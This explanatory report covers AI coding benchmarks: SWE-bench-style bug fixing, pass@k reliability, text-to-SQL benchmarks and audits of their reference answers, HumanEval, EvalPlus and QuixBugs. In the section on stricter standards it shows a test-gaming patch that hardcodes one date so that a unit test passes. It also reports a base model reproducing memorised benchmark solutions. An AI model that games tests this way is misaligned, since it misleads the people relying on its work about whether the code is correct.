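# AI coding ability: from SQL queries to single-file bug fixes, and how far the gains extend to other software work

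## How coding ability is measured and what it would mean for it to generalise

AI coding systems are language models, and programs built around them, that people use to write and change software. Around 2023 these systems could draft a simple database query, which a person then had to check. Within about two years they could fix most well-described bugs confined to one file. Programmers also do a lot of other work. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) cites 2019 research by Meyer and colleagues in which developers spent only 15% of their time actively coding.

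Most evidence about coding ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method that let researchers compare systems. A benchmark score describes performance on those tasks under that scoring. The problem of generalisation is whether the score also predicts performance on other software work, and the answer depends heavily on which other work is meant.

### From continuing text to running code

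A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly complete with "mat". Larger models can continue harder texts. Given a sentence that introduces a Python function for downloading a file, they continue with the function's code. They need no separate mechanism for this because code is also text.

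A chat assistant puts this into the form of a conversation. The software gives the model a transcript that ends with the user's request, and the model continues it with the assistant's reply. The model keeps nothing in memory between replies, so the software resends the whole conversation each time. A plain chat assistant can't test the code in its reply, so the user has to run it and paste any error message back in.

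An agent can run the code itself. The model works inside a harness, a program that offers it tools such as reading a file, editing a file or running a command. Instructions at the top of the transcript describe the tools and how to request them. When the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the transcript, and the model continues from there. By the definition in Willison's *What is agentic engineering?*, agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The loop lets an agent write a function, run it, read the error and try again. Willison (2025) describes this in *Designing agentic loops* as a step change in how useful models are for producing working code.

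An agent's score measures the model and the harness together, as the AI company Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so two teams can test the same model with different harnesses and get different results.

### A bug one line long

Suppose a shop hires out tools by the day and charges for both the day of collection and the day of return. Its software contains this function:

```python
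def rental_days(first, last):
    return (last - first).days
```

A customer who rents a drill on 1 March and returns it on 3 March has had it for three days, but a program that subtracts the dates charges for two. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. The program doesn't crash, but it undercharges every rental by a day.

The function lives in a repository, the stored files and change history of a project. Someone who notices the undercharging can describe it in an issue, which is a report or request attached to the repository. A programmer or an agent then prepares a patch, a proposed set of edits:

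```diff
-    return (last - first).days
+    return (last - first).days + 1
```

A pull request is a patch submitted to a project for review, a term that the hosting service GitHub popularised. A maintainer of the project decides whether to accept the patch, and accepting it into the main code is called merging.

A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code behaves as required:

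```python
def test_counts_both_ends():
    assert rental_days(date(2026, 3, 1), date(2026, 3, 3)) == 3
```

Bug-fixing benchmarks commonly check patches automatically, using tests that fail before the bug is fixed and pass afterwards. The agent receives an issue and a repository and produces a patch, and the benchmark's software then runs the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of this type, a patch counts only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none that passed before. An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks for which its patch meets this standard.

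According to Anthropic, such scoring is fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but its main defect is that tests can reject valid solutions that differ from the expected pattern. For example, if an agent sensibly renamed `rental_days` and updated every use of it, the test above would fail because it calls the old name.

Contamination can distort scores in the other direction. Many benchmark tasks come from public projects, so the tasks and their answers may be in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce a fix without working it out, and its score may not carry over even to new bugs of the same kind. Gu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, cite studies in which models did worse on newer problems than on older ones, both in competitive programming and on SWE-bench.

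### Sizes of programming work

The hire shop needs work of very different sizes:

| Size | Example | New difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A query | Ask the database how many drills are out today | Matching a plain question to the right tables and columns |
| A function | Write `rental_days` from a description | Several steps of logic that must hold for every input |
| A fix in one file | Find out why customers pay too little and correct the line | Reading other people's code and locating the fault |
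| A change across files | Introduce half-day hire in prices, invoices and the calendar | Keeping distant parts consistent |
| A whole program | Build the booking system from nothing | Choosing a structure before any code exists |
| Years of upkeep | Keep the system running as tax rules, staff and suppliers change | Living with old decisions, and with faults that appear only in use |

Gu and colleagues use a coarser scale with three levels: a single function, a self-contained unit such as a file or class, and a whole project. They place SWE-bench at the project level because the agent has to work inside an entire repository, even if the final patch is short. They also separate size from logical complexity, since a thirty-line function can contain a very hard algorithm, while renaming something in two hundred files is long but routine. Some researchers therefore measure tasks by how long a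 skilled person needs for them, and summarise a model by its time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### Three senses of "generalise"

The most familiar sense is generalisation to longer tasks. Two years before the one-line patch above, somebody might have noticed that invoices were a day short and added 1 in the invoice file, without changing `rental_days`. Once the patch was merged, invoices would charge four days for a three-day rental. An agent that repairs the function correctly has still failed at the job unless it looks for every place that uses the function.

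Commentators disagree about whether a long project is more than a collection of short tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay, leans towards the view that it is not. It argues that debugging one simple bug feels like an intrinsically one-hour task, but hardly anything feels intrinsically year-long, and most large software projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. On an extreme version of this view, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* argues the opposite, drawing on its author's experience of building Scalyr, a service that ran across thousands of servers. Fixing Scalyr's problems one at a time would have been unsustainable, so the work consisted of seeing a pattern across many faults and finding one change that would remove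 the whole category. The author credits that ability to years of earlier large projects.

Whether skill at small coding tasks extends to large projects depends largely on what happens to mistakes. If a project took twenty steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going right, all twenty would go right only 36% of the time. But steps are rarely independent, and an agent that notices a bad step can redo it. The view that a large project is just a series of small tasks therefore looks strongest where errors show up quickly, and weakest where a poor decision does no visible harm for a year.

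A second sense is generalisation to other kinds of work. In testing, the agent must write a check that exposes the missing day when nobody has pointed to it. If it reads the faulty function and writes a test to match the current behaviour, the test will assert that the answer is 2 and will fail once someone fixes the bug. In design, someone has to decide whether a drill returned at eight in the morning counts for that day at all, and no existing test settles that. In review, the agent must spot the missing `+ 1` in a colleague's long pull request. Refactoring means rewriting working code without changing what it does, often to make it more readable or easier to change later. Gu and colleagues point out that such qualities are hard to quantify and depend on the project.

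Other kinds of software work have separate benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues list SWT-Bench for writing tests that reproduce reported bugs, Commit-0 for rebuilding whole code libraries, and SWE-Perf for making programs faster. A model that resolves a high share of bugs will not necessarily score well on any of these.

The remaining sense concerns stricter standards applied to the same task. Here is a patch that passes the unit test:

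```python
def rental_days(first, last):
    if first == date(2026, 3, 1):
        return 3
    return (last - first).days
```

A patch that passes its one test without calculating correctly is worthless, but a second test would expose it. A patch is harder to catch if it calculates correctly but duplicates a helper function the project already has, ignores the project's naming rules and comes with no test of its own. It passes every automatic check, and a maintainer may still send it back. According to Gu and colleagues, reviewers look at whether a change follows the repository's style, introduces new bugs, preserves the guarantees that other code depends on and has robust tests. They think users' experience has lagged behind the rapid gains on benchmarks partly because much of what people want from software can't be reduced to automated unit tests.

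One can measure the gap by assessing the same work against different standards. The research organisation METR (2025) had an agent attempt 18 issues from two large open-source repositories, then assessed the results with both the original programmers' tests and manual review. Since both methods assessed the same patches, any difference between their results comes from the standard.

An agent can succeed in one of these senses and fail in another. One agent might build the shop's whole booking system overnight, with hundreds of passing tests, in code that no maintainer would agree to look after. Another might write one-line patches that maintainers merge unaltered, but be useless at finding faults that nobody has reported. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) treats such gaps separately. It starts from agents that do well on a benchmark of AI research tasks and considers what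 would still separate them from a company's best engineers. The gaps include longer tasks, codebases of more than 500,000 lines, work from a vague description with no tests supplied, and several projects that depend on one another. For the gap left by vague descriptions and missing tests, Jurkovic's median estimate was 3 months of progress at the 2024 rate, Lifland's was 6, and that of forecasters from the firm FutureSearch was about 18.

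### What "reliably" can mean

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can fix `rental_days` on one try and fail on the next. "It can reliably fix such bugs" might therefore mean that it succeeds at least once in several tries, in a large share of tries, or every time.

If an agent has probability *p* of succeeding at a given task on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. Its chance of succeeding on all *k* tries, called pass^k, is $p^k$. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with *p* = 75% passes three times in a row only about 42% of the time. The same agent passes at least once in three tries more than 98% of the time.

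In practice nobody knows *p*, and researchers estimate from a limited number of runs. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k from *N* runs with *C* successes:

$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The formula counts groups of runs. Say an agent fixes a bug in 3 runs out of 10. There are 120 ways to pick three runs, and 35 of those groups contain only failures, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three runs is 85 out of 120, or 71%. Only one group contains three successes, so the estimated chance of succeeding three times out of three is below 1%. The average success rate over the same ten runs is 30%.

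An average score also doesn't show how consistent an agent's results are on each task. One agent might solve half of a benchmark's tasks on every try and the other half never, while another solves every task half the time. Both score 50%. With three tries per task, the first agent still scores 50%, whether a task counts as solved after one success or only after three. The second scores 87.5% if one success is enough and 12.5% if all three tries must succeed. The first is much easier to work with, since its user can learn which jobs to give it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this consistency by averaging $(2p-1)^2$ over the tasks, where $p$ is the agent's probability of solving a given task. This gives 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

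These gaps are large in real systems. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond bug fixing, scores are two to three times higher for passing at least one of three trials than for passing all three. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested business workflows rather than programming, with 20 tries at each of 507 tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of tasks, but its estimated rate of succeeding all 20 times was under 18%. Rankings also depended on the measure used, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fifth on average success and second on succeeding every time. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which ran each of 500 tasks ten times, many publications report only the average, too often from a single run.

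Which figure matters depends on who checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If a programmer at the hire shop reads every patch, a wrong one wastes a few minutes. If patches go live unread, a wrong one costs the shop a day's hire on every rental until someone notices. A good automatic check can replace the programmer, because the agent can keep trying until a patch passes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes work where the agent can do this throughout. But passing only shows that a patch does what the check measures, and the worthless patch would pass the single test above.

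For each body of evidence, when AI systems improve on one size of task, one kind of work and one standard of success, how much do they improve on the others? And does "success" mean succeeding once, on average or every time?

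## Writing SQL queries from questions in plain English

The smallest job at the hire shop was to find out from its database how many drills are out today. The database consists of tables, with a row for each rental or tool and a column for each fact about it. People get information out by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases of this kind. Text-to-SQL is the task of turning an ordinary question into a query. Its benchmarks have moved from small, tidy databases towards the large, messy ones that companies use, so the task is a good test of whether a narrow skill holds up as conditions become more realistic.

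### From a question to a query

Suppose the owner asks, "How much have we charged for rentals that included a power tool?" The database has a table called `rentals`:

| id | customer | charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abel | 40 |
| 2 | Baker | 30 |
| 3 | Cole | 50 |

It also has a table called `items`:

| rental_id | tool | kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drill | power |
| 1 | sander | power |
| 2 | saw | power |
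| 3 | ladder | access |

Whoever answers the question, whether a person or an AI system, first has to find the relevant tables and columns. The charges are in `rentals`, but only `items` shows which tools are power tools. The next step is to choose a join, which matches rows of one table with rows of another. Here an item belongs to a rental if its `rental_id` equals the rental's `id`. Then comes writing the query and running it:

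```sql
SELECT SUM(r.charge)
FROM rentals r
JOIN items i ON i.rental_id = r.id
WHERE i.kind = 'power';
```

This query matches every item with its rental, keeps the power tools and adds up the charges. It runs without an error and returns 110.

The right answer is 70. Abel paid 40 once, for a rental with two power tools, but the join produces a row for each tool:

| customer | charge | tool |
|---|---|---|
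| Abel | 40 | drill |
| Abel | 40 | sander |
| Baker | 30 | saw |

A correct query picks out the rentals first and then adds up their charges, so that each one counts once:

```sql
SELECT SUM(charge)
FROM rentals
WHERE id IN (SELECT rental_id FROM items WHERE kind = 'power');
```

The double count in the first query produces no error message, so the owner gets a believable number that is 40 too high. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases "deceptive failures". If the query had instead contained a misspelt column name, the database would have rejected it with an error message, which an agent could have read before trying again.

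People who know their data can often catch these errors. A blog post from March 2025, *SQL help from ChatGPT*, describes a personal catalogue of technical books. The blogger's own join had the same fault as the one above, so a search for "planning" returned eight rows for three books, one row per author. ChatGPT fixed this with a new query. The blogger then asked for a search by author that listed every author of each book. ChatGPT's query ran but left out the co-authors. The blogger had expected this from reading the query, confirmed it by running it, and got a working version on the second try. Someone who knew neither SQL nor the books could easily have assumed the first list was complete.

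### Scoring a query by its result

There are usually many ways to write a correct query, so benchmarks mostly compare results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions for which a system's query returns the same result as a reference query written by a person. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, define it in this way, where $V_n$ is the result of the reference query for question $n$, $\hat{V}_n$ is the result of the system's query and $N$ is the number of questions:

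$$\mathrm{EX}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(V_n=\hat{V}_n)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the two results are equal and 0 if they are not.

A wrong query can pass by luck. A system might try to avoid the double count by writing `SUM(DISTINCT r.charge)`, which adds up each different amount once. On the tables above this returns 70, so it scores as correct. But if another customer pays 30 for a power tool, the query leaves that payment out. When Zhu and Choi (2026) used matching results as the training signal for a model, they found an average false-positive rate of 32.8% (*Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*).

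Scoring programs can also mark a correct query wrong. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for "a list of customers". A good answer might contain customer numbers, names or both, but most scoring programs accept only one reference query. These programs also differ in how they treat row order, extra columns and empty results, so two groups can publish different scores for the same queries.

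### Spider, BIRD and Spider 2.0

Three benchmarks mark the move towards realistic databases:

| | Spider (2018) | BIRD (2023) | Spider 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 200 | 95 | 213 |
| Average columns per database | 27 | 54 | 744 |
| Average length of a reference query, in words and symbols | 18.5 | 30.9 | 148.3 |
| Human score | – | 92.96% | – |
| Best score at launch | 12.4% | 55.90% | 21.3% |

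The 12.4% score on Spider uses a different measure, exact matching, which compares the parts of a query with those of the reference query. The score also predates large language models, so it is a poor guide to how hard Spider is by current standards.

For *Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), 11 students spent about 1,000 hours writing and reviewing 10,181 questions and their SQL queries. The databases came from college courses, tutorials, textbook examples and Wikipedia tables, and had about five tables each. The researchers tidied the databases by hand, for example by changing the column name `stu_id` to `student id`. They left out vague questions and any that needed outside knowledge, and gave the systems the specific values to use in each query.

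Spider tested systems on databases they had not seen in training, which made the task much harder. One system of the time, TypeSQL, scored 33.0% when the training and test questions could be about the same databases, but only 8.2% when every test database was new. Later systems built on large language models largely overcame this difficulty. By 2024 the best of them, which used OpenAI's GPT-4, had an execution accuracy of 91.2% on Spider.

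Li and colleagues collected databases for BIRD that average 549,000 rows, compared with about 2,000 in Spider, and left much of the messy data uncleaned. One database stores salaries as text with "US$" and commas, so a query has to remove these and convert the salaries to numbers before averaging them. Some questions depend on a fact that isn't in the tables, such as a bank's rule that only accounts of type "OWNER" can get loans.

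BIRD's usual setting supplies the missing fact along with the question. GPT-4 scored 54.89% with that fact and 34.88% without it. The data engineers and database students who took the test also scored about 20 points lower without it, falling from 92.96% to 72.37%. A good part of the difficulty is therefore knowing what the data mean. Anyone who used AI to write SQL queries in 2023 also had to check them, because even the best system got more than four questions in ten wrong when given the relevant facts.

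*Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains 632 tasks based on databases behind real applications such as Google Analytics and Salesforce. Many tasks require an agent to read documentation, explore a database and write several queries, often more than 100 lines long. The tasks also use several dialects of SQL, because each database product has its own functions. The best agent, built on OpenAI's o1-preview, completed 21.3% of the tasks.

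Launch scores come from different systems and partly from different measures, so it is more informative to follow the same system across all three benchmarks. Lei and colleagues report these execution accuracies for two methods of the time, using a version called Spider 2.0-Snow, in which the system only has to write SQL for databases on the Snowflake platform:

| Method | Spider | BIRD | Spider 2.0-Snow |
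|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL | 86.6% | 57.4% | 2.2% |
| CHESS | 87.2% | 66.7% | 1.3% |

Their analysis of the failures suggests why. The agent's success rate was 10% on databases with nested columns, where a single cell can contain a whole list or record, and 27% on the others. It was 12% on tasks that depended on an outside document and 27% on the rest. In a sample of 300 errors, 28% involved the wrong tables or columns. Another 8% involved faulty joins, partly because large company databases often don't record which columns link one table to another, so the model has to guess from the column names.

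A lack of SQL knowledge seems to have mattered less. When the researchers gave DAIL-SQL the documentation for exactly the functions it needed, its score on another version of the benchmark rose only from 5.68% to 5.85%.

### Scores in 2026

Scores on BIRD have risen steadily since 2023. Its leaderboard page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists ChatGPT at about 40% in March 2023 and a system using GPT-4o at 71.83% in July 2024. The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin* reports that Google's Gemini-SQL2 reached 80.04% in June 2026, compared with about 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-xhigh and 70.9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a top leaderboard score of 82% by late August and puts GPT-5.6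 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s.

Scores on Spider 2.0-Snow rose much faster, from about 24% at launch to above 90% within eighteen months. The leaderboard on XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* page has listed a top score of 90.31%, and *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) gives a score of 93.97% in its May 2026 leaderboard snapshot.

Oddly, scores are now higher on Spider 2.0 than on BIRD, even though Spider 2.0 has the harder databases. This may be partly because XLANG Lab has published reference answers for Spider 2.0 so that teams can test themselves, which also lets them tune their systems to the benchmark, whereas BIRD's final test questions are secret. Each Spider 2.0 task also originally had one reference query, but according to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the maintainers found that many tasks had several valid answers with different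 results, and they have kept updating the scoring since. Some of the rise in scores therefore probably comes from fairer marking.

### Errors in the reference answers

On BIRD, the marking may be holding scores down. Execution accuracy depends on the reference queries being right, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups found that a large share of them are wrong. (Researchers have audited bug-fixing benchmarks for similar problems.)

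In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an agent and human experts to audit two benchmarks. The agent, which used OpenAI's o3, tested each reference query by running smaller queries against the database. Two people then independently checked everything the agent flagged, and the experts looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. They found faults in 263 of 498 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a smaller official set, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions whose reference queries were public.

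In about 58% of the faulty examples in each benchmark, the writer of the reference query had misunderstood the data or the structure of the database. In other examples, the writer got a fact wrong. One BIRD query treats enrolment from kindergarten to grade 12 as enrolment in grades 1 to 12. A Spider 2.0 query for weather reports swaps latitude and longitude. Four reference queries in Spider 2.0 multiply rows in a join or a similar operation and never remove the duplicates, as in the hire shop example. These queries all ran and got past the benchmarks' own reviewers.

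In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) audited 200 BIRD questions by hand. They also built a program that has models from several companies write their own queries and looks for cases where the results agree with each other but contradict the reference. *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected BIRD's development set, the 1,534 questions that researchers use for their own tests. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) also corrected this set, using a narrower check.

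| Audit | Questions | Share faulty or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | Spider 2.0-Snow, public part | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues, by hand | BIRD development set, sample | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues, automatic | BIRD development set | about 37% |
| Zhou and colleagues, automatic | Spider development set | about 27% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD development set | 27% |
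| *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* | BIRD development set | 17% |

The figures differ largely because the audits count different things. Jin and Zhu count questions with more than one reasonable reading. *MCI-SQL* kept a flawed reference query if the improved version returned the same result. The lowest figure comes from an audit in which experts checked only questions on which three language models disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake the models shared with the reference.

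Even 17% is far more than the gap between leading systems, which is often one to three points. Zhou and colleagues estimate that BIRD's development set can't reliably distinguish two systems less than about five points apart, or the top system from the next 20. BIRD's maintainers released a revised development set in November 2025, but it still contained 47 of the 68 errors that Zhou and colleagues had found by hand.

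To test how corrections affect rankings, Jin and Zhu drew 100 questions from the development set, corrected 48 of them and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The new order was only weakly related to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.32 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation). With only 100 questions, chance could explain some of the smaller moves, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points.

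CHESS gained partly because, in five cases, the reference query counted duplicates that CHESS had correctly removed. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, fell from 56% to 52%, partly because it had been getting credit for making the same mistake as the reference. On average, the corrections changed about 16 of a system's answers from wrong to right and 8 from right to wrong, so the faulty references had mostly made systems look less capable than they were. Alrashed and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by examining apparent failures on Spider, BIRD and a third benchmark. More than two-thirds were due to faults in the benchmark.

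AI has now reached BIRD's human score on corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev. Zhu and Choi trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 2,500 BIRD training examples after experts had checked them and corrected errors in 61%. The trained model writes 16 queries for each question and submits one that returns the most common result. It scored 93.0% when only the reference queries had been corrected, and 94.2% when the questions and supplied facts had been corrected too. The human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD's original test questions, so the comparison is approximate.

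### From tidy databases to a company's own

Scores fell steeply each time benchmarks moved to more realistic databases, and each time new systems recovered most of the loss within a few years. Some of the improvement also carries over from one benchmark to another. Zhu and Choi trained an older model on their corrected BIRD examples, and it was 12% and 14% more accurate on two versions of Spider 2.0 than the same model trained on the original BIRD data.

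But a good score on Spider 2.0 is a poor guide to how a system will do on a particular company's database. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*, three systems that scored 63–73% on Spider 2.0-Snow scored 27–37% on questions about the heavily nested data of one company, DevRev. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system and uses a different accuracy measure for DevRev, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Similarly, *GROUND* (2026) describes BEAVER, a benchmark built from private company databases, on which models that excel on public benchmarks do poorly.

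Much of the knowledge needed to query a company's own database has little to do with SQL. If the hire shop's owner asks for last month's income, someone has to know whether deposits count, and whether a rental belongs to the month it started or ended. *GROUND* mentions another benchmark, EntSQL, that tests this kind of knowledge, including internal metrics and reporting conventions. A model can't have learned a firm's private rules from public text, and BIRD's human participants also did much worse without the relevant facts.

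Companies can make the task easier by reorganizing the data the model queries. At the Chinese technology company Baidu, frequent joins made generated queries less accurate. *CoeusBI*, by Lian, Li and colleagues, describes a system at Baidu that joins the data into views in advance, so the model can usually query a single view. Thousands of people use the system every day. At the hire shop, a view with one row per rental and a column showing whether it included a power tool would have removed the cause of the double count.

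Another approach is to have a second program check each query and decline to answer if the query may be wrong. Alrashed and colleagues tested two such checks. One translates the query back into English and compares it with the question, and the other runs the query on small invented tables. Together they flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading system. The rest, more than a third, would have reached the user as ordinary-looking answers.

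## Writing single functions and repairing short programs

Unlike a SQL query, which has to be right for one database, a function has to work for every input that the rest of the program might give it. Between 2021 and 2023, language models went from getting most short functions wrong to writing most of them correctly. Much of the evidence comes from two small benchmarks, HumanEval for writing functions and QuixBugs for repairing them.

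### HumanEval

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 GB of Python code from GitHub. Public code already contains solutions to many well-known exercises, so the researchers wrote 164 new problems by hand and named the set HumanEval. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a docstring, a plain-English description that usually includes an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, and the benchmark runs it against hidden unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average.

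Here is one of the problems in paraphrase:

```python
def solution(lst):
    """Add up the odd numbers that are in even positions.
    For example, [5, 8, 7, 1] gives 12."""
```

Python counts positions from 0, so the odd numbers 5 and 7 are in even positions. One line of code can solve the problem, but the model has to apply "odd" to the numbers and "even" to their positions. Codex succeeded in 17% of its tries. Its success rate was 90% on a problem that only required adding 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% on one that required unscrambling text whose letters had been rearranged within groups of three.

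With one try per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, an open model whose training data included some code, solved 11.4%. Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions, reached 37.7%.

This skill barely extended to longer instructions. Chen and colleagues built docstrings by chaining simple steps, such as converting a text to lowercase or removing every third character. Each additional step cut Codex's success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a programmer who can follow two such steps should be able to follow ten.

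### Picking one answer out of a hundred

HumanEval also made pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries, a standard measure for code. Chen and colleagues collected 200 answers to each problem and estimated pass@k as the share of all possible groups of *k* answers that contain at least one success. Putting the observed success rate *p* into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if four answers are collected and one passes, the formula puts pass@2 at 44%, while counting groups gives 50%.

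Codex's score rose from 28.8% at pass@1 to 72.3% at pass@100. So for many problems it could write a correct function but usually didn't. A user with a hundred answers, most of them wrong, still needs some way to find a good one, and pass@100 assumes a perfect way of doing so. The results for Codex-S show how much depends on the method of choosing:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Write one answer | 37.7% |
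| Write 100 and keep the one the model rates most probable | 44.5% |
| Write 100 and keep one that passes the unit tests | 77.5% |

The model's own ranking of its answers recovered only a small part of the possible gain. Getting the rest required a person to read the answers or a test to sort them.

Even a few tests can filter out many wrong answers. On APPS, a set of harder problems from coding websites, Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems with one answer. Chen and colleagues then generated 1,000 answers per problem and discarded those that failed the three example inputs and outputs supplied with it. A single answer picked from the rest was correct 22.8% of the time. On the hardest problems, the same filter raised the score from 0.02% to 3.0%. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that also relied on example tests to cut a very large number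 of programs down to at most ten submissions.

Users of a coding assistant often have no tests, so in *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had the model write tests as well as answers. Their method groups answers that pass the same tests and scores each group by multiplying its number of answers by the number of tests they pass. Two answers that pass the same three tests score 6, while a lone answer that passes four scores 4. Choosing from the highest-scoring group raised the result of code-davinci-002, a later Codex model, from 47.0% to 65.8% on HumanEval. On difficult contest problems, the result rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%, probably because agreement between answers is a useful sign only when a fair number of them are right.

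### More tests for the same problems

Scores on HumanEval quickly approached the maximum. The best score for a single answer, not picked from several, was 37.7% for Codex-S in 2021 and 47.0% for code-davinci-002 in 2022, and GPT-4 reached 88.4% in 2023. But most problems had fewer than ten tests, so some wrong answers passed.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced EvalPlus, a system for finding such answers. ChatGPT first suggested about 30 inputs per problem, including unusual ones. A program then made many more by slightly changing these, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus ran each model's function and a reference solution on all these inputs and compared the results. The expanded benchmark, HumanEval+, averages 764 tests per problem.

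| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 answers that had passed the original tests turned out to be wrong. The models' ranking also changed, with two open models moving ahead of ChatGPT. One problem was to return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's function sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed the original tests because the numbers in them happened to come out sorted anyway.

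As with BIRD, some of the reference answers were wrong. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of the 164. One function that checks dates was missing a pair of brackets, so it rejected 31 December, and none of the original tests caught this.

The stricter tests in HumanEval+ lowered scores, but GPT-4 still scored 76.2%, twice what Codex-S had scored on the easier tests two years before.

HumanEval no longer distinguishes leading models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes it as saturated, and HumanEval+ as likely contaminated and close to its ceiling for the strongest models. Kadam also tested ten techniques meant to improve the quality of generated code. On the two models most accurate to begin with, almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.9 points. Yet none clearly changed correctness on contest problems published after the models were trained. So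 even comparisons of methods on HumanEval+ may not hold for new problems of a similar size.

Contamination has become severe in some models. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) cites earlier studies that found 8–18% of HumanEval in training datasets. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After solving one HumanEval problem, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next problems in the test set with their reference solutions, including a spelling mistake from the original. It reproduced 96.3% of the benchmark this way, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, but its score drops to 3.7% if every problem it reproduced counts as a failure. Its real ability is presumably somewhere in between, since a model may be able to solve a problem it has also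 memorised.

### Forty short programs with a bug

QuixBugs contains 40 short programs for classic tasks such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path through a network. Each has one bug, usually in a single line. In *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT*, Sobania, Hanna and colleagues (2023) removed the comments from the Python versions, pasted each program into ChatGPT and asked whether it had a bug and how to fix it. They did this four times per program and checked the answers by hand.

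ChatGPT fixed 19 of the 40 programs. Codex had fixed 21 in an earlier study, and CoCoNut, a system trained specifically on bug fixes, had fixed 19. Ten older repair tools had together fixed only 7.

ChatGPT fixed 19 of the 40 programs in at least one of four runs, a pass@4 score of 47.5%. It fixed only two programs in all four runs. Across all 160 runs, it produced 32 correct fixes, or 20%, so someone who asked once about each program could have expected about eight.

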